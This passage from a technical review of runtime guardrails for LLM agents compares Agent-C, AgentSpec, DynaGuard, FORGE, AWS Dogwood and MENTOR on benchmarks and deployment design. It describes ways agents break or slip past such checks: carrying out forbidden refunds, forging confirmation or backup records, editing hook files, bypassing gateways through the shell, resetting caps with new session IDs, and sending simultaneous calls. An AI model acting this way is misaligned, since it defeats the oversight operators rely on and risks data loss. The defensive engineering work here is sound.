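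| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% / 76.5% | – | – | 100% / 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% / 42.0% | – | – | 100% / 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% / 71.0% | – | – | 100% / 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% / 38.0% | – | – | 100% / 42.8% |

For the stronger models, the benefit was largest on the adversarial tasks. Without a guardrail, Claude carried out the forbidden request in 5 of the 17 shop tasks and 2 of the 17 airline tasks. In one, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, and Claude tried to issue it although its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, no model completed a forbidden request.

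The abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that Agent-C raised Claude's conformance from 77.4% to 100% and its utility from 71.8% to 75.2%. The 77.4% is an average over all 199 tasks, including adversarial ones. On the 165 ordinary tasks, Claude conformed about 86% of the time without Agent-C. The abstract's utility figures don't match the paper's results, which average 66.1% without Agent-C and 69.3% with it. A later abstract, for the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives these lower figures. The utility gain is a little over three percentage points in both versions.

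The comparison with AgentSpec is weaker than it looks in the table. AgentSpec applies its rules exactly, so an agent can break the policy only by doing something the rules don't cover. In one case, the agent identified a customer and then tried to open someone else's order, and no rule checked who owned it. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to AgentSpec's inability to refer to the state of the tools. But AgentSpec's conditions are ordinary Python functions, and it is hard to see why one couldn't look up the order's owner. Some of the difference between AgentSpec and Agent-C may come from how they wrote the AgentSpec rules. They also left AgentSpec and DynaGuard out of the tests with Claude and GPT-5, reasoning that neither guarantees conformance, so the results don't show how much Agent-C improves on a simpler guardrail with a strong model.

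### What 100% conformance means

Agent-C's 100% result follows from its design. It lets a call run only if the trace still satisfies the rules, and Kamath and colleagues prove that any session that ends normally has followed them. The experiment confirms that the software works as proved. The rules can still fail to express what the shop wants, as two of the printed rules show.

The shop's policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The rule for returns accepts a payment method if it matches the original or its identifier contains the text `gift_card`. The researchers call this a faithful translation, but the rule would accept a gift card that doesn't exist, so the refund tool or another rule would have to reject it.

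The second rule concerns the customer's consent. The policy requires an explicit "yes" before the agent changes an order, and the researchers added a tool, `action_confirmed`, to record it. The rule for cancelling an order requires an earlier `action_confirmed` call with the same order number. The agent makes that call itself, so if it records a confirmation without asking the customer, the trace still satisfies the rule and the run counts as conforming. Conformance is also a poor measure of usefulness. With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B followed every airline rule but failed to complete 64% of the tasks.

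### Whether enforcement helps an agent finish its work

Kamath and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues both report that blocking calls also makes agents more successful. This is plausible because a refused write can't spoil the final database and the model gets another chance.

Part of Agent-C's gain, however, comes from how it counts utility, since a run that breaks the ordering rules gets none. Suppose an agent without a guardrail opens an order before identifying the customer, then makes the right exchange. That run gets no utility. With Agent-C, the agent identifies the customer first and makes the same exchange, so the run gets full utility, although the customer ends up with the same goods. Without a guardrail, Qwen3-32B conformed in only 37.7% of the ordinary shop runs, so its utility there could not have exceeded 37.7% even if it got every exchange right. The rise to 53.3% combines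 better task performance with better ordering, and only a count of completed tasks that ignores conformance could separate the two.

Reddy and colleagues provide cleaner evidence, because they used the benchmark's own test of whether the final database was correct. The gain was concentrated in the 26 airline tasks in which at least one check refused a call, where gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

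Their result provides less evidence about ordering rules. One of the four checks was an ordering rule, which refused to let the agent change a record it had not read during the session. But nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation check, which needs no history because it reads only the current state of the reservation, such as the fare, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown.

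Enforcement also didn't help or did harm in some cases. AgentSpec's robot completed 58.6% of the safe tasks without rules and 54.3% with them. DynaGuard more than doubled Qwen3-32B's conformance in the shop but cut its utility from 25.5% to 9.6%. At the airline, the same model had slightly higher utility with AgentSpec than with Agent-C, even though AgentSpec let more violations through. Claude's airline gain of 1.5 points is about as large as the reported variation between runs.

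Rules can also improve performance by encoding a good strategy. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) constrains an agent that learns the grammar of a computer language from documentation and test runs. Some of its temporal rules are for safety, such as never using the test data for training. Others encode a learning strategy, and the choice of strategy significantly affected the agent's performance. Like Agent-C with closed models, the system samples again when the model makes a choice the rules forbid. A backup rule doesn't encode a strategy for the task, so an operator should expect it to protect the data, ideally with little lost work, but not to improve performance.

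### A second model as the judge

Instead of formal rules, DynaGuard uses a second language model to read the policy and judge each call. In the τ-bench test, it allowed agents to open orders before they had identified the customer, and in one adversarial task it let an agent cancel another passenger's reservation. In the tea-kettle case, it missed the early lookup and then blocked so many calls that the agent never finished. Running a second model also takes memory and time. With Qwen3-32B on the ordinary tasks, DynaGuard needed 81 GB of graphics memory, compared with 70 GB for Agent-C. Both took about eight minutes per task, compared with five and a half without a guardrail.

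This test probably understates what the approach can do. The judge had only 8 billion parameters, and its developers had shown its strengths on a different task. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes a model that checks written answers against rules it has not seen before and explains each violation, so that the model that wrote them can revise them. With this feedback, Ministral-8B's score rose to 63.8% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Such a judge is less suited to tracking the order of calls, which a few lines of code can do perfectly.

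A judging model works best for conditions that no one can write as a formal rule. It can judge from a conversation whether the customer really agreed. It can also detect that an employee who asked the agent to "tidy up the old test accounts" didn't mean the accounts of 40,000 paying customers, or that an unfamiliar script will empty a table. The policy can stay in English, so no meaning is lost in translating it to a formal language.

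An operator can also tune how readily a judge blocks actions. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), a judge model checks each action that would change something before an automated script performs it. The model receives the task, the screen, the proposed action and the actions already taken, and outputs yes or no. The system blocks the action if the probability of "no" reaches a threshold, which its developers set using a separate collection of examples. A lower threshold stops more harmful actions but causes more false blocks. No setting eliminates both kinds of error, and even a rare wrong "yes" does serious harm if it leads to the loss of a database.

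Changing a judge's rules is also less dependable than changing a line of code. Guard models often learn to associate certain content with fixed labels, so a new policy in the prompt may not change their verdicts, according to *SingGuard* (2026). *SingGuard* trains its model on the same content under different policies, with the correct answer worked out separately for each policy. An operator who edits the policy for a judge without this training should test whether its decisions change too.

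For the database agent, code should check whether a verified backup came before the deletion. A second model could judge facts that code can't establish, such as whether the employee agreed to delete this particular batch. Its judgment would be a better source for `action_confirmed` than the agent's own report, but the approval would be only as reliable as that second model.

### Several agents and faster checks

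AgentSpec and Agent-C both treat the history as a list, which can be misleading when several agents work at once. If one agent makes backups and another deletes records, the log may show the backup first only because it finished a moment earlier, even though the deleting agent had no information about it.

FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records a graph of which events could have influenced which. A tool's result comes after the call that produced it, and an agent's action comes after the messages it has received. Events without such a connection have no order. The rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases, where `:-` means "if":

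```
BackedUp(e, x) :- VerifiedBackup(e, x).
BackedUp(e, x) :- DependsOn(e, f), BackedUp(f, x).
Deny(a)        :- Deletes(a, x), not BackedUp(a, x).
```

The second line applies to itself, so it can follow a chain of any length, from a backup through a message to the second agent and on to the deletion. If no such chain exists, FORGE refuses the deletion. (This version, like Agent-C's `before`, has no limit on the backup's age.)

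Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false. If the record of a backup goes missing, FORGE blocks a legitimate deletion, which is the safer mistake. But in a rule that blocks emails containing secret data, a missing record of the secret would let the email be sent. Rules for dangerous actions should therefore require a recorded fact before the agent can proceed.

Datalog always reaches an answer on a finite set of facts, unlike a general solver. A rule's author can also use a classifier's output as a fact, so a rule can combine an exact check on the order of calls with a model's judgment about meaning.

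*Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites an earlier result for this system, then called PCAS, in which compliance across several leading models rose from 48% to 93% and the runs PCAS monitored had no violations. The 93% and the zero violations must measure different things, and a working monitor should produce zero violations, just as it should produce Agent-C's 100%. This second-hand result doesn't show how the system would compare with Agent-C on the same tasks.

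*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents ContrAgent, which compiles each rule into a state machine in advance, so that checking a call means following one transition. The paper claims only that ContrAgent is "competitive with" model judges, classifiers and other guardrails on four benchmarks, but each check took a tiny fraction of the time that a model-based guard needs, and repeating a check always gave the same verdict.

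A compiled state machine or a short function in a hook is enough for a single database agent with one backup rule. Agent-C's solver becomes worth using when the policy grows to dozens of rules about orders, owners and payments. FORGE's graph becomes worth using when one agent makes the backup and another deletes the records.

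## Where to put the check and how to keep its record reliable

AgentSpec, Agent-C and FORGE all assume that every deletion reaches the check and that the trace is accurate. Whether this is true depends largely on where the operator installs the check. A hook in the harness, a gateway and the database receive different information, and different people can change them. They also behave differently when they break. A check *fails open* if the call still runs when the check crashes or times out, and *fails closed* if the call doesn't run.

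### A hook in the harness

Claude Code gives a pre-call hook the tool's name and arguments, the session's identifier, and the location of the conversation's transcript. It does this for the built-in shell and for tools from MCP servers, so a hook can check every call the model makes. The hook receives a shell command only as text.

By default, a hook that fails doesn't block the call. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a script blocks the call if it prints a refusal or exits with code 2. Claude Code treats any other failure code as an error that doesn't block the call. A Python script that crashes exits with code 1, so a bug in the backup check could let every deletion through. If the script exceeds its time limit, Claude Code cancels it and the call can still go ahead.

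A short wrapper makes the check fail closed:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
if ! timeout 5 python3 /opt/agent/check_backup.py; then
    echo "The backup check refused this call or did not finish." >&2
    exit 2
fi
```

The Python script exits with code 0 if it has no objection. A refusal, a crash or a delay of more than five seconds results in code 2. The wrapper offers no protection if someone deletes or renames it, because the resulting "file not found" error has a different code.

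The hook, its record and the transcript are files on the agent's machine. An agent with a shell can edit any file its user account can edit, so it could record a backup that never happened. Managed settings protect the hook's registration but not the record. The operator should keep the record under another account, or have a separate service write it.

### A gateway between the agent and its tools

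A gateway runs outside the agent's machine. Amazon's AgentCore Gateway can relay calls to MCP tools, other agents and language models. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the agent can't reach the rules or the stored history. Only people with the right permissions in the company's AWS account can change the rules.

If the whole gateway stops, it relays no calls, so it fails closed unless the agent has another route to the tools. The effect of a partial failure is less clear. AWS warns that enforcement of history-based rules "fails" if the gateway's role lacks permission to obtain an identity token, without saying whether the call still runs. The same documentation doesn't cover a policy engine that crashes or times out. An operator should trigger these failures in a test account before relying on the gateway.

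The larger weakness is that a gateway can't check calls that don't pass through it, such as commands in the harness's own shell. Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from AWS, tries to fix this. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), it uses the operating system's controls to limit the agent to four routes out of the sandbox: a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a relay for MCP tools and a network gateway. All four check the same rules and write to one history. A rule can therefore block web requests after the agent has read customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script to read it.

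Strands Box also misses some actions. If the operator grants the agent direct access to a folder, the operating system handles reads and writes there, so the rules don't check them and the history doesn't record them. The rule about web requests would therefore not cover a customer export in that folder. Marc Brooker of AWS also concedes that the interpreters are complex code and that a bug in them could let an agent bypass the rules. The software is a developer preview for Macs with Apple's own chips, and Linux support is planned.

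### The database itself

The database receives every request to change its data, including requests from a forgotten script or an engineer's laptop. But it has no record of the agent's session and can't distinguish a backup from any other large read. The developer can have the backup tool record the backup as a row in a protected table. `delete_records` then calls a database function that checks for that row before deleting anything.

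This check normally fails closed. If the function crashes or exceeds the database's time limit, the database undoes the whole transaction. The function can also lock the records it is about to delete, so nobody can change them between the check and the deletion. If the connection drops before the database confirms the deletion, the agent may not know whether it took effect and should look for the records before trying again.

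An operator can't add a function to someone else's service, so PocketOS could only use the protections that Railway offered. For scripts on a company's own servers, AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes Rex, a program that runs scripts in a language with no built-in access to the machine. Rex supplies each operation, such as reading a file, and checks it against a Cedar policy when the script calls it, so the policy applies to what the script does rather than to its name.

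| | Harness hook | Gateway | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can check | Every call the model makes, but only the text of shell commands | Calls that pass through it, with their results | Every change to its data, from any program |
| What it misses | What scripts do; other programs and people | The shell, and direct connections | The agent's other actions, unless a tool records them |
| Who can change it | Anyone who can edit its files, possibly the agent | Administrators of the gateway | The database's owner |
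| If it crashes or times out | The call can run, unless a wrapper prevents it | No call passes if the whole gateway is down; test partial failures | The database undoes the deletion |

The permanent blocks for the customer database and the final check for changed records belong in the database itself. The gateway is a good place for rules that combine several tools, such as backups and approvals. A hook is mainly worth adding if the agent keeps shell access.

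### How Dogwood reaches a decision

AWS released Dogwood, the language for the gateway's history-based rules, in August 2026. It extends Cedar. Each rule is either a `permit` or a `forbid`, and they follow Cedar's precedence. A rule can also contain a `temporal` block that refers to earlier events in the session.

AgentCore records up to three kinds of event for each call, according to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*. A `request` event holds the call's arguments. A `response` event adds the result when the tool returns successfully. An `error` event means that a rule blocked the call or that the tool failed.

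The condition `formerly within 15m` is true if a matching event happened in the last 15 minutes. The condition `a since within 15m b` is true if b happened in the last 15 minutes and a has held ever since, like the S operator in the backup rule. Rules can also count events or sum a field across them. The logic is in the same family as the one Hublet and colleagues use.

When a call arrives, the policy engine finds the relevant earlier events and checks whether each temporal condition is true. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood's interpreter puts the result into an ordinary field, and Cedar then makes the decision as usual. But Cedar's analysis tools, which find conflicts between rules, don't work on temporal conditions. AWS gives this as its reason for creating a separate language.

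### The backup rule in Dogwood

Suppose the gateway calls the group of database tools `CustomerDB`, and `create_backup` returns `verified: true` only after testing a copy in the separate backup store. This version treats imports as changes and exempts deletions:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"CustomerDB___delete_records",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
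)
unless temporal {
    !AgentCore::Action::"CustomerDB___import_records"::request{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.database: context.input.database
    }
    since within 24h AgentCore::Action::"CustomerDB___create_backup"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.database: context.input.database,
        output.verified: true
    }
};

permit (
    principal,
    action in [
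        AgentCore::Action::"CustomerDB___create_backup",
        AgentCore::Action::"CustomerDB___import_records",
        AgentCore::Action::"CustomerDB___delete_records"
    ],
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
);
```

The `forbid` blocks a deletion unless a verified backup of the same database succeeded in the last 24 hours and nobody has requested an import since. `context.input.database` is the database in the proposed deletion, and `input.database` is the one in the earlier event. The `permit` is needed because the gateway denies by default, and a refused backup never produces a `response`.

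The rule looks for the backup's `response` but the import's `request`. The following trace shows why:

| Time | What happens | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent calls `create_backup` | `request` |
| 9:04 | The copy passes its test | `response`, with `verified: true` |
| 9:10 | The agent calls `import_records` | `request` |
| 9:12 | The import fails after adding 1,200 customers | `error` |
| 9:15 | The agent calls `delete_records` | The rule refuses it |

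If the rule looked for a completed import, it would find none and allow the deletion, even though the backup lacks 1,200 customers.

Applying the rule to the trace can still give the wrong result when calls overlap. Suppose a backup starts at 9:00, an import runs from 9:01 to 9:03, and the backup reports success at 9:04. The copy may lack the imported customers, but the backup counts as current under the rule because both of the import's events come before the backup's `response`. The operator can block each operation while the other is running, or rely on the database function to find records that changed after the copy began.

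In most of its examples, AWS writes the condition as a `permit` instead, so any other `permit` that covers the call allows it even when the condition fails. For example, its launch post gives a banking agent separate `permit` rules for trades, including one that requires a recent price and another that requires approval for large amounts. Under the documented rules of precedence, a $30,000 trade with a recent price and no approval would go through, although the post lists it as refused. Another rule in the post is meant to stop trades after 15 minutes without contact from an adviser, but as printed it permits them only after that time.

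AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a tool that drafts rules from English and checks them with Dogwood's compiler. The compiler can reject a misspelled tool name, but it can't detect a rule that is valid but backwards, so AWS tells users to compare each rule with the sentence it came from.

### Three transfers at once

An agent can send several calls without waiting for the first to finish. In an AWS example reported by InfoQ, an agent that may transfer at most $5,000 sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. The table shows the total the rule calculates as each transfer arrives, before any has finished.

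| Transfer | Total of `response` events | Decision | Total of `request` events | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Refuse |

The rule that adds up responses lets $6,000 through, while the rule that adds up requests stops at $4,000. Dogwood includes the current call in the total of requests but not in the total of responses, because the call has no response yet. The rule that adds up responses can therefore exceed its cap even when transfers arrive one at a time, but by at most the amount of the last transfer. When transfers are simultaneous, the excess has no limit.

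AWS's launch post states that each session can have only one authorization request at a time. This puts the decisions in order, so the second decision can take account of the first request. It doesn't make the second transfer wait for the first to finish.

A refused transfer may also use up part of the cap. According to AWS's reference page, there is one `request` event for each "authorized" request, but according to its post on drafting rules, every attempt counts, even a refused one. If the agent next tries to send $500, the total is $4,500 if only authorized requests count and $6,500 if refused ones count too. Counting refused requests is safer but wrongly blocks the $500 transfer. An operator can find out which rule applies by sending those four transfers in a test.

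The cap of 2,000 deleted customers per session needs the same treatment. The number of customers removed appears only in the response, so a rule that checks requests can't use it. If `delete_records` takes a maximum number of customers as an argument and enforces it, the rule can add up those maximums instead. The agent then reaches the cap early if any deletion removes fewer customers than its maximum.

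### The same fault in a single-use approval

In AWS's example of a single-use approval, the agent may make a transfer if no transfer has *completed* since the last approval. Suppose the same rule applies to deletions from the database, and an employee approves one deletion of up to 800 customers. The agent immediately sends two deletions with different closing dates. Neither has completed when the gateway checks the other, so both pass and the agent could delete up to 1,600 customers.

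Replacing `response` with `request` in that rule doesn't work, because the current deletion's own request would count as having used the approval, and the rule would refuse every deletion. The operator can instead give each approval a number, make it a required argument of `delete_records`, and refuse the second request that uses it:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"CustomerDB___delete_records",
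    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
when temporal {
    exists (n: Long).
        (count for (t: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 24h (
                AgentCore::Action::"CustomerDB___delete_records"::request{
                    eventResource: resource,
                    input.approvalId: context.input.approvalId
                } && tp(t)))) == n
        && n > 1
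};
```

The first deletion brings the count to one, so the rule allows it. The second brings the count to two, so the rule blocks it. A companion rule must require a genuine approval with that number in the last 24 hours. The approval comes before the first deletion, so it expires before that deletion drops out of the count.

If refused attempts count as requests, a deletion refused for lack of a backup also uses up the approval. In that case, the agent should make the backup before it asks for approval, or the employee will have to approve twice.

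The database can avoid the problem altogether by marking the approval as used and deleting the customers in one transaction:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE approvals SET used_at = now()
 WHERE id = 'A17' AND used_at IS NULL;
-- if this changed no row, stop and roll back
DELETE FROM customers WHERE approval_id = 'A17';
COMMIT;
```

This assumes that the approval tool has already marked the customers it covers. If a second transaction tries to use approval A17, PostgreSQL makes it wait for the first to finish, and by then the approval has already been used. If the deletion fails, the database also restores the approval.

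### What the record needs

AWS published Dogwood's interpreter for testing the language, not for running in production. A company that builds its own enforcement also has to build the record. According to InfoQ, AWS asks such a company to provide, among other things, trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and separation between customers.

The timestamps should come from the recorder's clock. If the agent's machine supplies them, a wrong clock can make a two-day-old backup look recent, or make an import that ran after a backup appear to have run before it.

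Authentication means the recorder can identify the sender of each event. Only the backup tool should be able to report a verified backup. If the agent can write to the log directly, it can record a false backup event and satisfy the rule without copying anything.

The record must survive a restart. The recorder should save each change before the call runs, and each backup only after it succeeds. If the system crashes after an import is recorded but before it runs, the false entry leads to one extra backup. If imports were recorded only after they ran, a crash could leave one out of the record, and the agent could then delete customers missing from the backup.

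The names the rule looks for also have to stay the same. If a developer renames the `verified` field, the rule no longer finds any backup and refuses every deletion, which someone will soon notice. If the developer renames `import_records`, the rule no longer finds any imports, so it keeps accepting old backups and nobody receives an error.

Keeping histories separate prevents one person's actions from counting as another's. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that the gateway identifies a session by both its ID and the caller's authenticated identity. If the operator turns authentication off, everyone who sends the same ID shares one history, so one employee's approval could permit a deletion by another.

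The record can also hold personal data, since it contains arguments and results. An agent that deletes former customers' records should not leave their details in its log. Its tools can return batch numbers and counts instead. The company still needs to set a date for deleting the log.

### New sessions

The application that calls AgentCore chooses the session ID, and a new ID starts an empty history. The agent then has to make another backup to satisfy the backup rule, but a cap starts again from zero, and a ban on email after reading personal details no longer applies. The application must therefore create the ID itself and keep the model from changing it. AWS warns that a cap isn't a security control against callers who can choose their own session IDs.

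AWS recommends a new session for each conversation. If each user has a fixed session ID, a cap covers all of that user's conversations, but unrelated tasks then share a history and have to wait for one another's decisions. History-based rules don't work if every request gets a new ID. For the database agent, one session per deletion job suits the backup and approval rules. A daily limit on deletions belongs in the database, where starting a new session can't reset it.

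A session expires after 24 hours without activity. The `response` event can arrive shortly after the tool returns, so the agent should wait for it. Otherwise, if the agent deletes too soon after a backup, the gateway refuses a legitimate call.

### Calls outside the gateway and changed rules

A web request the agent sends with `curl` never enters the gateway's history, so an import made that way doesn't cancel the backup. The gateway also misses some calls between AWS services. AWS doesn't apply temporal rules between a gateway and an agent in a different account or region. If a request passes through the company's own servers, they must forward the identity token that connects the request to its session.

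When a change to a temporal rule ends the open sessions, the next call returns an HTTP 409 error, and the application has to start a new session and resend the call. An application that does this automatically also resets every cap, so an agent that has already deleted 2,000 customers could delete 2,000 more. Administrators should change rules between jobs, or have the application stop and ask a person. A hook has no safeguard for rule changes by default, so the new version of the script reads a record that the old version wrote.

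### AWS's current limits

AWS's documentation differs from its launch post on two points, and the documentation is the better guide on both. The figures in the table are from August 2026.

| | Documentation | Launch post |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal rules per policy engine | 25 | The price includes the first 100 |
| Temporal operators per rule | 3 | – |
| Longest period a condition can cover | 24 hours | 24 hours |
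| A call without a session ID | Fails if the engine has a temporal rule | AgentCore creates an ID |
| Regions | 16 of the 19 listed | – |

The missing session ID matters most, because if AgentCore created a new ID for each call without one, every such call would have an empty history and no cap would ever apply to it. The operator can check this with a single test call.

The 24-hour limit rules out conditions such as "a backup in the last week". Dogwood also can't yet require a later action, such as a report after each deletion, though InfoQ says AWS plans to add such rules.

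### Several agents on one task

If one agent makes the backup and another deletes the records, both need the same history. Two agents that log in separately have separate histories, even if they send the same session ID. The gateway then refuses the deletion despite the backup, and each agent gets its own cap of 2,000 customers.

Two agents can share a history if both work for the same employee within AgentCore. AWS creates a signed token at the first gateway, containing the session ID and the employee's identity, and passes it on when one agent calls another. Each later gateway uses that identity and session, and the agents can't alter either.

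Dogwood's `count` in AgentCore can't enforce a rule that requires approval from two people, because it counts events, and one person could approve twice. InfoQ mentions an operator for counting distinct values in the open-source language, but AWS's documentation for the gateway describes only counts and sums of events. Until the gateway's documentation includes such an operator, the approval tool should check that two different people have approved and return a single result.

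AWS's Greenlight service drafts rules, shows which recorded calls they would have blocked, and deploys them to the gateway or to Strands Box. It does not yet support multi-agent systems, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). AWS plans rules for handing work between agents and for locks, which would stop two agents from using the same resource at once.

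## Refusing, warning or asking a person

When a check finds no current backup of the data a model is about to delete, it can refuse the call, warn the model or ask a person. Refusing the call doesn't depend on anyone's judgment at that moment, so the deletion can't run without a backup, however confident the model is. But if the rule is wrong, or the model can't work out what to do instead, the task stalls.

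A soft warning leaves the decision to the model. That helps when the model has information the rule doesn't account for, such as that the records are test data, but it also lets the model proceed despite a correct warning. An approval prompt brings in a person, who may know whether a customer really asked for the deletion. But people who see many prompts tend to approve them out of habit.

### Refusing once or ending the run

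*AgentLTL* compares a lenient and a strict response on seven models and twelve types of workflow. The tasks use arithmetic tools with names such as `tool_a`. In one task, the agent fetches a list of numbers, sends odd numbers to one tool and even numbers to another, then passes the results to a tool that adds them. The longest tasks need 50 tool calls.

The researchers ran each model 360 times in each of three settings:

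- **Baseline:** the harness lets every call run and scores the finished trace.
- **Block-and-warn:** the harness refuses a call that breaks a rule and warns the model. If the model's very next call is identical, the harness runs it. This is a soft warning, because repeating the call overcomes the refusal.
- **Soft-block:** despite its name, this is the harsher setting. Repeating the call doesn't help, and the harness ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

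The compliance score is the share of a task's rules that the agent followed, with more weight on rules about order. A score of 1 means it followed all of them.

| Compliance | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
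| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. The researchers write that soft-block was the worst setting for four models, but their figures show this for only three: Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6.

The next table gives the share of runs that ended with the correct number.

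| Correct answers | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn raised accuracy by about two percentage points on average, but only because two models improved a lot, while the other five got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had often reached the right answer by calling the tools in the wrong order, and it was right less often when the harness enforced the order. Soft-block lowered accuracy for every model.

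These results don't show that hard blocks work worse than soft warnings. Soft-block also ended runs, so the model couldn't recover, which probably explains most of the setting's poor results. The experiment didn't test a harness that kept refusing a bad call but let the run continue, which is how most operators would enforce a backup rule.

Under block-and-warn, models rarely used the option to insist on a call. The harness issued about 135,000 warnings, and the model repeated the call after 2.4% of them. The rate was 4.1% for rules about arguments and 1.1% for rules about the overall order of calls. But one weak model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, received about 96,000 of the warnings, or more than 260 per run. It usually dropped the exact call it had been warned about, then broke a rule with a different call.

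### What arithmetic tasks can show about deletions

The arithmetic tools only return numbers, so the experiment can show how models react to a refusal but not how much harm a violation could do. Adding two numbers too early does no damage, but if a model insisted on one deletion in 42, the same 2.4%, the company could lose a database.

The models also had no shell, so they couldn't reach the forbidden result by another route, which is the main hazard of a permanent block. Tool names such as `tool_a` gave no hint of danger either. A model might be more careful with a tool named `delete_records`, or more persistent because an employee had asked for the deletion.

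A soft warning is useful only if the model repeats legitimate calls and drops harmful ones. The experiment's most important gap for soft warnings is that it can't show whether models can tell the two apart, because its rules were always right. The researchers generated them from the correct solution to each task. If models drop nearly every call after a warning, as they did here, a soft warning will stop almost as much legitimate work as a hard block.

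The researchers warn that enforcement can itself do harm when actions have lasting effects. Ending a run halfway through a series of changes can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, if the harness ends the session when the database agent has imported only half a file, someone has to find out which customers are missing. Refusing the next call and keeping the session open is safer, because the agent or a person can then finish or reverse the work.

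### A refusal that names a permitted next step

Anand and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be told how to proceed as well as what it may not do. When their system, MENTOR, refuses a call, it suggests a permitted one.

MENTOR turns the rules into a graph before the agent starts work. Each point in the graph represents what the rules still require. The agent chooses each call but doesn't control its result, such as whether a backup succeeds. MENTOR marks a call as *unsafe* if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. It marks a call as *progressing* if it brings the agent closer to completing something it still has to do.

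Suppose an employee asks the database agent to delete one batch of old accounts. The rules require a verified backup first and a report afterwards, and any deletion makes the backup out of date. The marks would then change as follows:

| What has happened | Unsafe calls | Progressing call |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | `delete_records`, `done` | `create_backup` |
| The backup succeeded | `done` | `delete_records` |
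| The agent deleted the batch | `delete_records`, `done` | `send_report` |
| The report succeeded | `delete_records` | `done` |

A call such as `run_query` is neither unsafe nor progressing. MENTOR allows it and adds a reminder of the unfinished work to the result.

The graph also shows dead ends. Suppose the report has to go by email, and another rule forbids email after the agent has read personal details. Reading a customer's details before sending the report breaks neither rule, but the agent can't send it afterwards. MENTOR would mark the read as unsafe, while a check for only past violations would allow it.

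MENTOR checks arguments separately, and a solver can suggest a corrected value. In one test, a user asks for a business-class seat on a 1.5-hour flight. The company's manual forbids this without an urgent business need, so MENTOR refuses the booking and suggests the same call with economy class.

AgentSpec blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs of that task but didn't suggest an alternative, and five runs ended without a flight. DynaGuard caused a worse stall on another task. It refused 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly treated each one as needing the user's confirmation. Its refusals gave this reason, but the agent had no way to meet the supposed requirement.

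The researchers compared the systems on their own benchmark, MANTRA. The table shows how often an agent completed a task correctly in a single attempt, averaged here over four open-weight models.

| Type of task | No guardrail | AgentSpec | Progent | DynaGuard | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 56% | 65% | 58% | 36% | 76% |
| Treating patients | 51% | 48% | 48% | 48% | 72% |
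| Shop | 31% | 39% | 34% | 26% | 48% |
| Airline | 45% | 51% | 46% | 36% | 65% |

MENTOR had the highest average in every row, but it didn't do best with every model. On company operations, Qwen3.6 succeeded in 84% of attempts with AgentSpec and 79% with MENTOR, a difference that could be due to chance. Two closed models gained less than most of the open ones. GPT-5.4 mini improved by 6 to 18 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by up to 12 but didn't improve on the airline tasks.

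The suggestions plausibly caused much of the gain, and the stalled runs support this. But the systems also used different rules, and the comparison doesn't include a version of MENTOR with only its suggestions removed, so it can't show how much an operator would gain by adding a suggestion to an existing refusal.

Some models also don't follow good advice. In one task, the agent had to check which foods were in stock before giving one to a patient with low magnesium. MENTOR refused Llama 3.1's attempt to give the patient milk and suggested the stock check. The model tried other calls, repeated the refused one and never treated the patient.

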